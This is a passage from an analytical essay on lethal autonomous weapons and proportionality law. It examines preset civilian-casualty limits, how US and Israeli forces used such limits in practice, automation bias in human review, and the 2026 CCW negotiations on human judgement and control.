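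Limiting the harm from each attack also does not limit the total harm. If the weapon makes 40 attacks, each with an upper estimate of 1 death and an expected 0.5 deaths, together they would kill about 20 people. That total does not by itself make any of the attacks unlawful, because each one has its own military advantage. But the advantage may shrink as the enemy loses tanks and starts to withdraw, so the last ten attacks may gain much less than the first ten while the limit stays the same.

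A commander could also avoid the limit by dividing an attack into parts. With a limit of 1 expected civilian death per attack, the commander could not use one large bomb expected to kill 6 civilians against six tanks, but could use six small bombs each expected to kill 1.

Programmers can add a limit *B* on the total:

Σ *u*(*xᵢ*) ≤ *B*

Several weapons operating in the same sector have to share one running total. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft contains a simpler safeguard, which limits the number of attacks as well as the types of target, the area and the duration. Zając quotes a suggestion that software could also adjust a target's value according to how many others the army has already destroyed. Each of these conditions is easy to check, but each requires someone to justify another number.

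A limit on harm also doesn't ensure that precautions are taken. A weapon constrained only by such a limit may, like Arkin's prototype, choose a large bomb when a small one would work as well and kill fewer people. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that the duty to take precautions also applies to the choice of weapon system, so commanders may not use an autonomous weapon if another available system would achieve the same result with less civilian harm and no significant extra risk to its operators. The software can compare the bombs it carries, but it may lack information about what else the headquarters could have sent, or whether the attack could have waited until the residents were out. A threshold on harm therefore guarantees at most that an attack is proportionate. To guarantee that the attack is lawful, the specification also needs conditions on the target and on precautions.

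### Objections to putting a price on a tank

The phrase "price tag" comes from a critic of the idea, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso. In a 2020 book that Zając quotes, Amoroso argues that setting an acceptable number of civilian deaths for each set of targets would trivialise the proportionality assessment. He gives three reasons, two of them from Markus Wagner and Louise Doswald-Beck.

Wagner wrote in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment is "impossible to determine a priori". Zając agrees if this means that nobody can value a radar without knowing anything about the war or the battle. But if it means that nobody can value one an hour before the attack, Zając argues, armies could not lawfully use artillery or torpedoes either, because these also take time to arrive. This argument defends short delays well but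 gives weaker support to target values that the staff revise every few days.

Zając's reply also leaves open who should set the threshold. In an earlier essay, *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, Wagner (2012) described a general who watched two hours of live video from another continent and then ordered the destruction of a compound, although there were civilians inside. The general thought the civilians should have known the compound was now a target because insurgents had been coming and going with weapons in plain view. Wagner wrote that if a senior officer can apply the law so questionably, it is unclear whose analysis programmers should encode. A conservative threshold would have to follow the strictest reasonable commander, who might accept no civilian deaths for some targets.

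Doswald-Beck objects that it is "impossible to state that a factory is worth *x* civilians". Zając accepts that nobody can defend a figure as exact as 241. But he thinks reasonable people can agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive, and that killing one civilian to do so usually is not. If they could never agree on such cases, commanders and judges could not apply the rule.

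This is his best reply, because a threshold needs only a number on the safe side of the disagreement, which is easier to find than an exact exchange rate. But by definition, the harm must be acceptable in every case that a conservative threshold permits, and Zając claims this only for most cases. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise say that one civilian per tank would "generally" be reasonable, and they rely on the commander not to launch the weapon when a tank would not justify even one death.

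Amoroso's third reason is that a threshold cannot reflect who would die or indirect harm, such as deaths after an attack cuts off a city's electricity. He thinks the lives of some civilians, such as children, should count for more. Zając rejects this because ranking civilians could encourage armies to treat the lower-ranked groups as targets. For indirect harm, he thinks the staff should give the weapon a database of power stations, hospitals and waterworks, which rarely move during a war. This would work well for these sites, but less well for a school where displaced families arrived yesterday.

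Zając answers the complaint that a price tag is inhuman by arguing that doctors also use formulas drawn up in advance, for example to decide who should receive vaccines first. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with health budgets, since the residents beside the tank gain nothing from the attack. His comparison with ordinary soldiers is more convincing. Pilots and tank crews rarely know how destroying one tank will affect the wider battle, so they already treat one enemy tank much like another.

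Amoroso and Tamburrini accept part of the proposal in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, but they call it "overly permissive" to rely on human control only at the planning stage, especially where civilians are present. They would relax control in two cases that resemble Zając's first two methods: known targets that planners can map in advance, and well-structured settings without civilians. Even then, a human would have to approve each attack beforehand.

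There is also the practical objection that fully autonomous weapons would be ineffective for most operations, because they could lawfully attack only remote targets with little chance of civilians nearby (Wagner 2012). Zając replies that they would lose little of their usefulness at sea and in the air. The same aircraft could fly autonomously where there are no civilians and under human control elsewhere, so an army would not have to buy a machine it could rarely use.

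### What a simulated test can establish

A threshold supplies the exact condition that a simulated search for failures needs. If the upper estimate for strike *i* is *uᵢ*, the margin is

*mᵢ* = *T* − *uᵢ*,

and a strike with a negative margin is a failure. With a limit of 1, strikes with upper estimates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 have margins of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05. The search would concentrate on variations of the third strike, perhaps by adding a resident or moving the tank closer to the block, to see whether the weapon ever attacks when the estimate is above 1. Testers can check the expiry date, the area and the running total in the same way.

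These checks show whether the software obeys its limits, but a weapon that always estimated zero deaths would pass them. Testers therefore have to check the estimates separately, which they can do in simulation because they know how many people are in each building. If they place four people in the flats and two in the cellar, and the weapon attacks with an upper estimate of one death, it may have underestimated the harm. They can repeat this in many buildings to measure how often the estimates are too low, at least for residents who behave like the simulated ones.

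Testers can also label some simulated tanks as abandoned and count how often the weapon attacks them. Suppose it attacks every working tank it finds and 40% of the abandoned ones. In a sector where half the tanks are abandoned, 5 out of every 7 tanks it attacks will be working. The test gives commanders the error rate that Zając says they must take into account. They still need to know what share of the tanks in the real sector are abandoned, and decide whether the resulting average advantage justifies the limit.

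Testers should count refusals too, since a weapon that never fires passes every test of its limits. In the midday case, they could compare how many assaulting tanks and how many abandoned tanks the weapon attacks. Lowering the limit would probably reduce both numbers, and the test cannot determine which balance is best.

Passing all these tests shows only that a weapon follows its instructions in the simulated cases. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves compare preset limits to rules of engagement rather than to legal thresholds. In their view, the law judges the commander's decision to use a weapon with those limits in that place. If the limit of 1 was too high for the targets in the sector, a weapon could pass every test and still carry out disproportionate attacks.

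Better scenarios would make the tests more realistic, but would not determine whether a strike was lawful. The *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with questions about legal compliance for each scenario. A tester could run a weapon through these scenarios and report every strike that exceeded the weapon's limit, but someone would still have to answer the legal questions about the strikes within it.

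## What have numerical casualty limits done in practice?

Armies have set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths since soon after 2001, and officers, rather than weapons, have applied them. The United States used such limits in Iraq and Syria until 2018, and Israel used them in Gaza from October 2023. Commanders in both countries could change the limits quickly, and Israel's limit rose most on the day Hamas attacked. People who worked on targeting for each country say their forces rarely compared estimated civilian deaths with actual ones.

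### How a limit works

A casualty limit determines who may approve a strike. Staff estimate how many civilians the strike will kill, and the officer in charge compares the estimate with the limit for that kind of target. The officer may decide if the estimate is within the limit, but otherwise has to ask someone more senior. In US practice that could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president, according to Defense Daily, which interviewed people who had worked with the limits.

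A numerical casualty limit is a policy rather than a legal rule, so a strike above it may be lawful, and a strike within it can still be disproportionate. The officer therefore still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage. The limit also depends on the target. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who helped command the US-led campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander.

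The table applies four real limits to the strike on the tank, with its 3 expected deaths and range of 1 to 8.

| Limit | Where it applied | Who decides on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most US targets during much of the Obama administration | Someone more senior |
| 5 | Israel's Level One | The officer, unless staff use the top of the range |
| 20 | Israel's standard from 7 October 2023 | The officer |
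| 30 | US forces in Iraq, 2003 | The officer |

Numerical casualty limits restrict only deaths, so they allow the same number whether the target is an assaulting tank or an abandoned one, and the person deciding has to tell the two apart.

### The American limits

Gersten traces the US casualty limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. The crew of an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking to his car in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

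Several months later, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree numbers in advance. As Gersten tells it, commanders wanted a way to answer the lawyers. If the limit was six and four people were near the target, a general could go ahead without further argument. On this account, officers introduced the number partly to make strikes easier to approve. Gersten is only one witness, though, and he thought commanders, not lawyers, should make such decisions. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a limit was valuable because it forced officials to discuss, before a campaign began, how many civilian deaths they would accept.

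For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30. Marc Garlasco, then a Pentagon intelligence analyst, later said that a strike on Saddam Hussein expected to kill up to 29 people was "not a problem", but that one expected to kill 30 needed permission from President Bush or Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* quotes him and cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn's report that officials almost always granted permission.

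Senator John Kerry gave a different threshold in a question reprinted by Common Dreams (2009). Citing a July 2003 newspaper report, he wrote that Rumsfeld had personally approved more than 50 strikes, each expected to kill up to 50 civilians. Garlasco and Defense Daily both give the limit as 30, so Kerry's second 50 may be a mistake. These strikes caused a large share of the civilian casualties in the air war. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) found that many of the air war's civilian casualties occurred in attacks on senior Iraqi leaders, but also credited the coalition with significant steps to protect civilians.

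The limit later fell, and for much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Officers still carried out some strikes that they expected to kill civilians. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes needed approval for a limit of 14 or 15. He would phone General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, in the middle of the night, and he said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

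The Pentagon removed the limits from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found them "either effective or useful". Garlasco thinks a broader approach has replaced them, in which forces train and plan for civilian protection, track casualties and learn from investigations. The Pentagon set out this approach in an action plan in 2022 and a formal instruction in 2023, and revised its joint targeting manual in September 2024 to include the lessons.

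### The Israeli limits in Gaza

Israel's casualty limits are better documented, mainly because of a New York Times investigation by Kingsley and colleagues (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or carry out strikes. They also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers familiar with them.

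Israeli forces use four levels of risk. Level Zero allows no risk to civilians, and the other three allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths per strike. The investigation describes how the rules changed:

| Date | What officers could approve |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often only strikes expected to harm no civilians; sometimes up to 5 deaths, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Up to 20 per strike, on the authority of mid-ranking officers |
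| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | Strikes that together endangered up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | More than 10 only with special permission, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | More than 10 only with special permission for nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

The order of 7 October also widened the list of targets. In earlier wars officers had mostly pursued senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers. Now they could also attack the lowest-ranking fighters at home with their families, under the same limit of 20. Killing one such fighter usually brings a much smaller military advantage than killing a commander, so a single limit for both is hard to explain as an attempt to approximate the proportionality rule.

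Senior generals or politicians approved strikes targeting a few Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Officers said one of these was the strike on Ibrahim Biari in late October. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, estimated that it killed at least 125 other people.

The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said in a statement that its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented and said that the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected the choice of targets and which precautions were feasible. A senior officer told the reporters that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

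These considerations are legally relevant because stopping an attack that threatens a country's survival brings a greater military advantage. But that reasoning applies to strikes that help stop the attack, and it gives much less support to a higher casualty limit for strikes on a junior fighter asleep at home.

### Restraint or permission?

Some evidence suggests that low limits protect civilians. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that harm falls when senior commanders set a limit of 1 or 5, because their message is clear. The figures from Gaza fit this. In October 2023 Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period anywhere since the group began work a decade earlier.

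However, other practices also changed that month. Israeli forces fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks of the war, often used one-ton bombs, and rarely gave the warnings that had been standard. Kingsley and colleagues describe two strikes on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the military telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone escaped. In October 2023 it gave no warning, and the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his family. With a limit of 5, the second strike might have gone to a senior officer for a decision, but a telephone call might have saved the family under either limit.

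With 20 deaths allowed per strike, 25 strikes at the maximum would have reached the daily limit of 500. Military officials said the order setting the daily limit was a precaution, meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, who had proposed preset limits for autonomous weapons in 2013, told the reporters that mid-ranking officers might mistake the limit for a quota they had to reach. The investigation does not report that any officer did so. The limit lasted two days, and after it was removed, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

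Garlasco's remark about 29 deaths is more direct evidence that people came to treat a limit as permission. The legal question was whether 29 deaths were excessive relative to the chance of killing Saddam Hussein that day. But according to Garlasco, an estimate of 29 deaths caused no difficulty, while an estimate of 30 required a call to Washington. A limit also gives staff a reason to keep their estimates just below it. An army could check for this by counting the estimates in its records just below and just above the limit. If 40 strikes had an estimate of 28 or 29 and only two had an estimate of 30 or 31, staff had probably adjusted either the plans or the arithmetic. The limit ought to encourage changes to the plan, such as choosing a smaller bomb.

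The high approval rates are harder to interpret. They could mean that Austin's approval added little beyond a delay, or that officers requested it only when they had a strong case. The records of requests leave out strikes that nobody proposed because the expected casualties were too high, and Gersten's "100 times out of 100" is a recollection, not a count. To measure how much a limit restrains strikes, researchers would also need the plans that officers dropped or changed.

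Pressure to raise a low casualty limit can come from within the armed forces as well as from an enemy attack. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Defense Daily that the zero limit went far beyond what the law requires. He argued that it lengthened the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Deaths caused by delay count against any conservative threshold, although neither he nor the limit's defenders offered figures for them. A government can legally abandon a limit that is stricter than the law requires, so the extra protection lasts only as long as the policy.

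In Israel the earlier standards ended within hours. Israel first tightened the limit for low-ranking militants 29 days later, after the heaviest weeks of bombing had begun and amid a global outcry. If Israel had been using autonomous weapons with a stored limit of 5, headquarters could have changed it to 20 that afternoon, and every weapon would have applied the new limit. Some Israeli commanders, by contrast, tried hard to keep to the earlier standards, according to the officers Kingsley and colleagues interviewed.

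### How good were the estimates?

Any limit is only as useful as the estimate that officers compare with it. In Gaza, they sometimes hacked a target's phone to find out who was nearby, or traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. For most low-ranking targets early in the war they lacked the time, and used a simple model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with the level before the war. Officers then assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as they had left the sector:

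estimated residents = residents before the war × share of people remaining in the sector

On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen family members had lived there before the war, and most of the neighbourhood's residents had since left. If a hypothetical 20% had stayed, the formula would give an estimate of about 3 people in the house (16 × 0.2). But dozens of relatives had moved in, and 52 people were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

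An estimate of 3 would have passed a limit of 5 as well as a limit of 20, so a lower limit would have helped only if it had been close to zero. The formula assumes that people leave each building at the same rate, but families in a war often gather in one house. Phone networks also failed, as they did across Gaza a few hours before this strike, and the outages made occupied buildings look empty. Both problems push the estimate down, so the errors would not cancel out over many strikes. The limit was therefore not conservative, because that would require estimates that are never too low.

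The estimates could also be out of date. Eight officers said hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In one attack on a money changer, the gap was seven hours, and the bomb killed two women after the target had left. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, starting in November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. The Israeli military's statement did not address questions about the model. Eleven officers said reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so nobody could measure the model's errors.

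US forces have had similar problems. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in 2003 he and his colleagues used old census figures for Iraq. He said that the Pentagon had not compared predicted with actual deaths in his more than 20 years working on the subject, and that it stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in Afghanistan in 2015. The Pentagon replied that so many factors affect civilian casualties that statistics on any one estimating tool are generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed because he had seen the predictions differ from the results.

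Lewis has the better argument. An enemy's behaviour can make any one strike go wrong, but over several hundred strikes the average error would still show whether the estimates tend to be too low. If staff predicted 50 deaths over 200 strikes and investigators found 150, commanders would know not to rely on a limit of 1 without first correcting the estimates. This comparison does not require agreement on how many deaths are excessive, so biased estimates are among the easier parts of the problem to fix.

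Sometimes the people approving a strike do not know that civilians are present. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Because the casualty estimate left out the people who died, the US limit that day could not have changed the decision, whatever its value.

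### How accepted harm changes without a number

An armed force can also come to accept more civilian deaths by changing how its lawyers interpret the law. In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (2025), Harvard Law School professor Naz Modirzadeh studied US military lawyers preparing for a large war against an opponent such as China. The study draws on doctrine, planning documents and conversations with current and former legal advisers from the United States and its allies.

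These lawyers think that two decades of fighting insurgents gave soldiers and the public mistaken expectations of how much care the law demands. They call this a "hangover" from counterterrorism. In a 2020 speech, Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, asked academics and campaigners to distinguish the law from policy. He said the next war might be a fight for national survival and that "we must not tie our hands". A casualty limit of zero is a clear example of the policy he wanted kept separate from the law.

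Modirzadeh accepts that the lawyers do not reject the law of war. They describe their work as a modest clarification, but she sees a far-reaching attempt to give commanders more discretion and outside critics less influence, in preparation for a war with very high civilian losses. Her study covers interpretation and planning, so it cannot show how many deaths US officers would accept in such a war. It does suggest that which decisions US officers regard as reasonable could change before any fighting starts. A programmer who based a limit on officers' views in 2015 might find that officers ten years later wanted a higher one, although the treaty had not changed.

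Commanders also depend on staff to find out where civilians are. The Pentagon's 2022 plan created posts for people who mapped civilian life around likely targets, updated the list of schools and hospitals that forces must not attack, and challenged planned strikes. In early 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting this programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that he offered them three options. Nine commanders chose the mildest, which would cut 65% of the staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. None chose to abolish it, though the Army's civilian leadership wanted to.

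The cuts went much further than the commanders had advised. Staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command, which said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, had one when the war with Iran began in 2026. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that Central Command had since refilled a handful of posts, and that the administration had lowered the rank at which officers could authorise lethal force. Under a casualty limit, lowering that rank has much the same effect as raising the limit, because a junior officer can then approve a strike that once needed a senior officer's approval.

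The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, confirmed much of this in May 2026. It found that Hegseth had announced no formal decision, but parts of the department had stopped the work anyway. The Army had ended funding for a database, due to open in October 2025, that would have recorded reports of civilian harm in a standard form. Staff could have used these records to compare predicted and actual deaths. The watchdog concluded that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

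US strikes killed 153 civilians in Yemen in the spring of 2025, by the Pentagon's count. On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports on the military's investigation, outdated intelligence led to the attack. Former staff of the programme say they would have checked the list of protected sites months earlier. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the cuts caused the deaths, and US forces made similar mistakes before the cuts and before the programme existed. Critics of the programme argue that existing rules already protect civilians and that more oversight could make commanders too slow.

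In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and Defense One reports that the commanders supported him. He wrote in a memo that this would be enough to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed, all of which take place after a strike. The proposal would also let the regional commands rebuild their own teams, which could improve an estimate before an officer compares it with any limit.

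## Does human review supply the missing judgement?

Human review can supply the judgement that a casualty limit leaves out if the reviewer knows what the attack is for, has time to think and is free to refuse. Human approval alone does not show that the reviewer exercised that judgement. Human officers applied the limits in Iraq and Gaza, and an officer can treat an estimate below the limit as permission. Whether a review supplies judgement also depends on when the reviewer looked at the attack, what they could see and which question they were answering.

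### Five chances to review an attack

| Point of review | What a reviewer can judge | What the reviewer cannot know yet, or can no longer change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | How often it underestimates deaths or attacks abandoned tanks in tests | What any particular tank is worth |
| Setting limits before a mission | How many deaths a typical tank in the sector would justify | What this tank is doing and who is at home |
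| Approving each attack | Whether 3 expected deaths are excessive for this tank | What will change after approval |
| Stopping an attack | Whether new facts have changed the balance | Anything that nobody has reported |
| Investigating afterwards | Whether the decision was reasonable on the information then available | The deaths |

Lawyers carry out the first review before the weapon reaches a battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers are not reviewing a particular attack, so they cannot decide whether three civilian deaths would be excessive, but they can examine test results and reject a weapon whose estimates of civilian deaths are usually too low.

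It may be unclear what to review. In a networked force, a drone might find a tank, software at headquarters might identify it and an artillery unit might fire, while a different combination might carry out the next attack. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. States might then have to review sensors and software that only sometimes contribute to an attack.

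Approval of each attack is the only stage at which a person can compare this tank with these residents before anyone fires, but that person may know only one side of the comparison. Johansen (2018), in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, cites a legal commentary on coordinated operations for the point that tank leaders and bomber crews cannot determine how important their target is to the whole. They have to assume that whoever gave them the mission has assessed it. A drone operator watching the apartment block might see a family come home but not know about the assault, while headquarters, which knows about the assault, does not see the family.

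The commentary leaves the decision to cancel such an attack to the level of command that started it. If the operator sees the tank's crew walk away, he or she has to report it to headquarters and receive an order back before the weapon strikes. When a bomb takes 40 seconds to fall, the power to stop it is of little use unless the operator is allowed to use it without asking.

Investigators arrive too late to save the residents, but they have more time than anyone else and can examine many attacks together. They might discover that a method of counting residents has produced low estimates for months. They can do this only if someone recorded the estimates and counted the dead, and officers interviewed about Gaza said reviews there rarely tried to do so.

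### Whose judgement does the law test?

Lawyers disagree about whose decision to assess when a weapon chooses its target an hour after launch. In 2015 Sebastian Wuschka argued that autonomous weapon systems could not be entrusted with proportionality assessments, and that using them would therefore always be unlawful.

Rebecca Crootof replied on the Völkerrechtsblog that his conclusion did not follow. She agreed that the machines of the time could not weigh harm against advantage, but thought that the law tested the commander who authorised the weapon, not the weapon. She thought commanders should generally not send such weapons on long unsupervised missions or into unknown territory, or use them without being trained in what they can do. A commander could also keep a human involved in each attack. Her example was a South Korean sentry gun that reportedly fired only after its supervisors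 had been consulted, although it allegedly had an autonomous mode.

A month later Rieke Arendt disagreed with both of them on the Völkerrechtsblog. She distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones by whether the machine has any discretion:

- **automated:** input *a* always leads to output *b*;
- **autonomous:** input *a* may lead to output *b*, *c* or *d*.

On this definition the Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon that Crootof used as an example, is only automated. It attacks whatever fits its parameters, so humans have already made the decision. But Arendt thought that a weapon with discretion itself decided to attack and therefore had to meet the reasonable commander standard. Programs could estimate the harm, and humans could assign values to targets beforehand, but nobody had found a way to quantify the final weighing of one against the other. She concluded that until somebody did,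 such a weapon could lawfully make only attacks unlikely to harm civilians.

Arendt's distinction depends on how fully we describe the input. A weapon that attacks some tanks and spares others seems to have discretion if the input is "a tank". But if the input is everything its sensors recorded, a trained model with no randomness always gives the same output, so even a sophisticated one would count as automated. The treaty also places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a weapon cannot be tried in court. Crootof's answer is more convincing as an account of who has to obey the law.

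Arendt nevertheless identified a difficulty that Crootof's answer shifts to the commander. The more a weapon can choose, the more possible attacks the commander has to assess before launching it. A commander can fairly easily be confident that a Harpy will attack only radars. Before launching a weapon that assessed proportionality itself, the commander would need to be confident in its judgements about attacks nobody had yet imagined, and engineers have no agreed set of correct judgements to test it against.

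Johansen, who was acting Judge Advocate General of Norway when she wrote, also treats the weapon as a weapon. She argues that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle but doesn't specify where. In her view, better technology makes the commander's task harder, because commanders have to know when to reassess an attack and when to overrule the machine. She thinks a commander should judge whether an enemy airfield or an air defence battery matters more to winning control of the air, but that a machine may be better at predicting whether a given munition will destroy either one.

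The choice between these views changes what an engineer should test. Suppose the weapon's camera records the tank's crew leaving after launch, but the software does not recognise this. Crootof would ask whether the commander had good grounds at launch to expect only lawful strikes, so the log could count as a pass. Arendt would assess the strike itself by the standard of a reasonable commander, who would have understood the pictures, so the same log could count as a failure.

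### Twenty seconds for each target

People often accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave participants a simulated flying task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were working correctly. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. An officer who checks a long list of mostly correct targets has a similar reason to stop looking closely, though the experiment did not involve targeting.

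The best-known report of this in war is an April 2024 article by the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described Lavender, a decision-support system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and having "zero added value as a human". According to the article, officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

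The 20-second check concerned who the target was, not whether the civilian harm was excessive, so the officer could have corrected every mistaken identity without considering proportionality. Early in the war, the limit of 20 civilian deaths applied even to strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. A strike could therefore be close to approval once the target was correctly identified and the estimated deaths were below 20.

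A longer check would have been feasible. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 60 targets finishes in 20 minutes. Half an hour on each would take 30 hours, which four officers could manage in a day. If an army finds targets faster than its officers can examine them, it can assign more officers or attack fewer targets, so doing neither is a choice about how much judgement each attack receives.

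Review can also go wrong when the officer takes it seriously. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, and others have examined how decision-support systems change what a reasonable commander knows and asks. In the tank example, an officer who sees "3 expected deaths, limit 5" on the screen would naturally ask whether 3 is less than 5. An officer without those numbers might ask who lives in the block, whether the assault is really coming and what would happen if the strike waited until morning.

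These systems also give commanders access to more information, and the law may then require more of commanders. Suppose the software has stored drone footage of the crew leaving but ranks it 400th among the day's reports. The headquarters has the footage, and a reasonable commander must make reasonable use of the information available. It is debatable whether a report that nobody had time to open was available in this sense. Johansen expects the law to require better situational awareness as weapons become more precise, which suggests that an army is not excused for missing a report because it bought a system that collects more than its staff can read.

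Reliance on the software could also undermine the standard itself. If nearly all officers come to follow its recommendations, a court that asks what a reasonable commander would have done may find that such a commander would have followed them. The software's output would then help set the standard that the human reviewer is supposed to apply to it.

### Officers also make mistakes

In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), the lawyers Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller object that much of this debate compares machines with an idealised soldier. They argue that real soldiers experience fatigue, fear, anger and cognitive biases, and that critics of autonomous weapons overestimate how well soldiers comply with the law. A fair test would compare the machine with an army's actual officers.

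They are right about the comparison, and surveys of officers and lawyers support them, since the respondents disagreed with each other and divided along political lines. Having one of these people review a machine's decisions adds that person's biases too. There is little evidence that humans judge proportionality reliably, so this reason for requiring a human to approve every attack is poorly supported.

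But a fault in software that thousands of weapons share can affect all of them on the same day, whereas a person who makes a mistake about one tank won't necessarily repeat it. Johansen thinks such systemic errors are harder to excuse in law than a tragic accident. Armies have a practical reason to agree, because a model that treats a silent phone network as proof that a building is empty will do so across a whole city during a power cut. A reviewer who knows about the power cut can catch the error, even if they are worse than the model at counting residents on an ordinary day.

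Armies could partly test whether human review helps by comparing officers alone, software alone, and officers who see the software's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers correctly estimate the number of people in a building 60% of the time, the software does so 80% of the time, and officers with the software do so 75% of the time, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Human review would then make the estimates slightly less accurate than the software's alone, and the army should let the software do the counting. The experiment could not measure how well each group decides whether 3 deaths are excessive, because there is no observed answer to check those decisions against.

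### What governments agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's expert group had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Much of the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, concerned the role of humans.

The ICRC wanted binding rules. It holds that before activating a weapon, users must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called on states to keep paragraph 36 of the draft, which required "human judgement and control" and listed practical measures for achieving them. The paper also asked for rules that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

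Pakistan had explained the two terms a year earlier, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. For Pakistan, human judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on that judgement, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. The distinction is useful because a reviewer may be able to stop an attack without knowing why the tank matters, or may understand the attack but be unable to reach the weapon.

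The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records a debate over the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Supporters of the original wording feared that the new order would let a machine exercise the control. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon throughout its operation. In its view, humans can also exercise judgement when they design the system, set its limits and activate it.

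Singapore objected to a proposal that humans should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This argument is strong for air defence, where the targets are missiles and there may be few civilians nearby, but much weaker for an attack on a tank that has been standing beside an apartment block all day.

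Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become merely remote or procedural. The ICRC told delegates that existing law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. By the last day its text referred to "control and human judgment". Hankyoreh 21 lists what states had removed since June, including:

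- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works;
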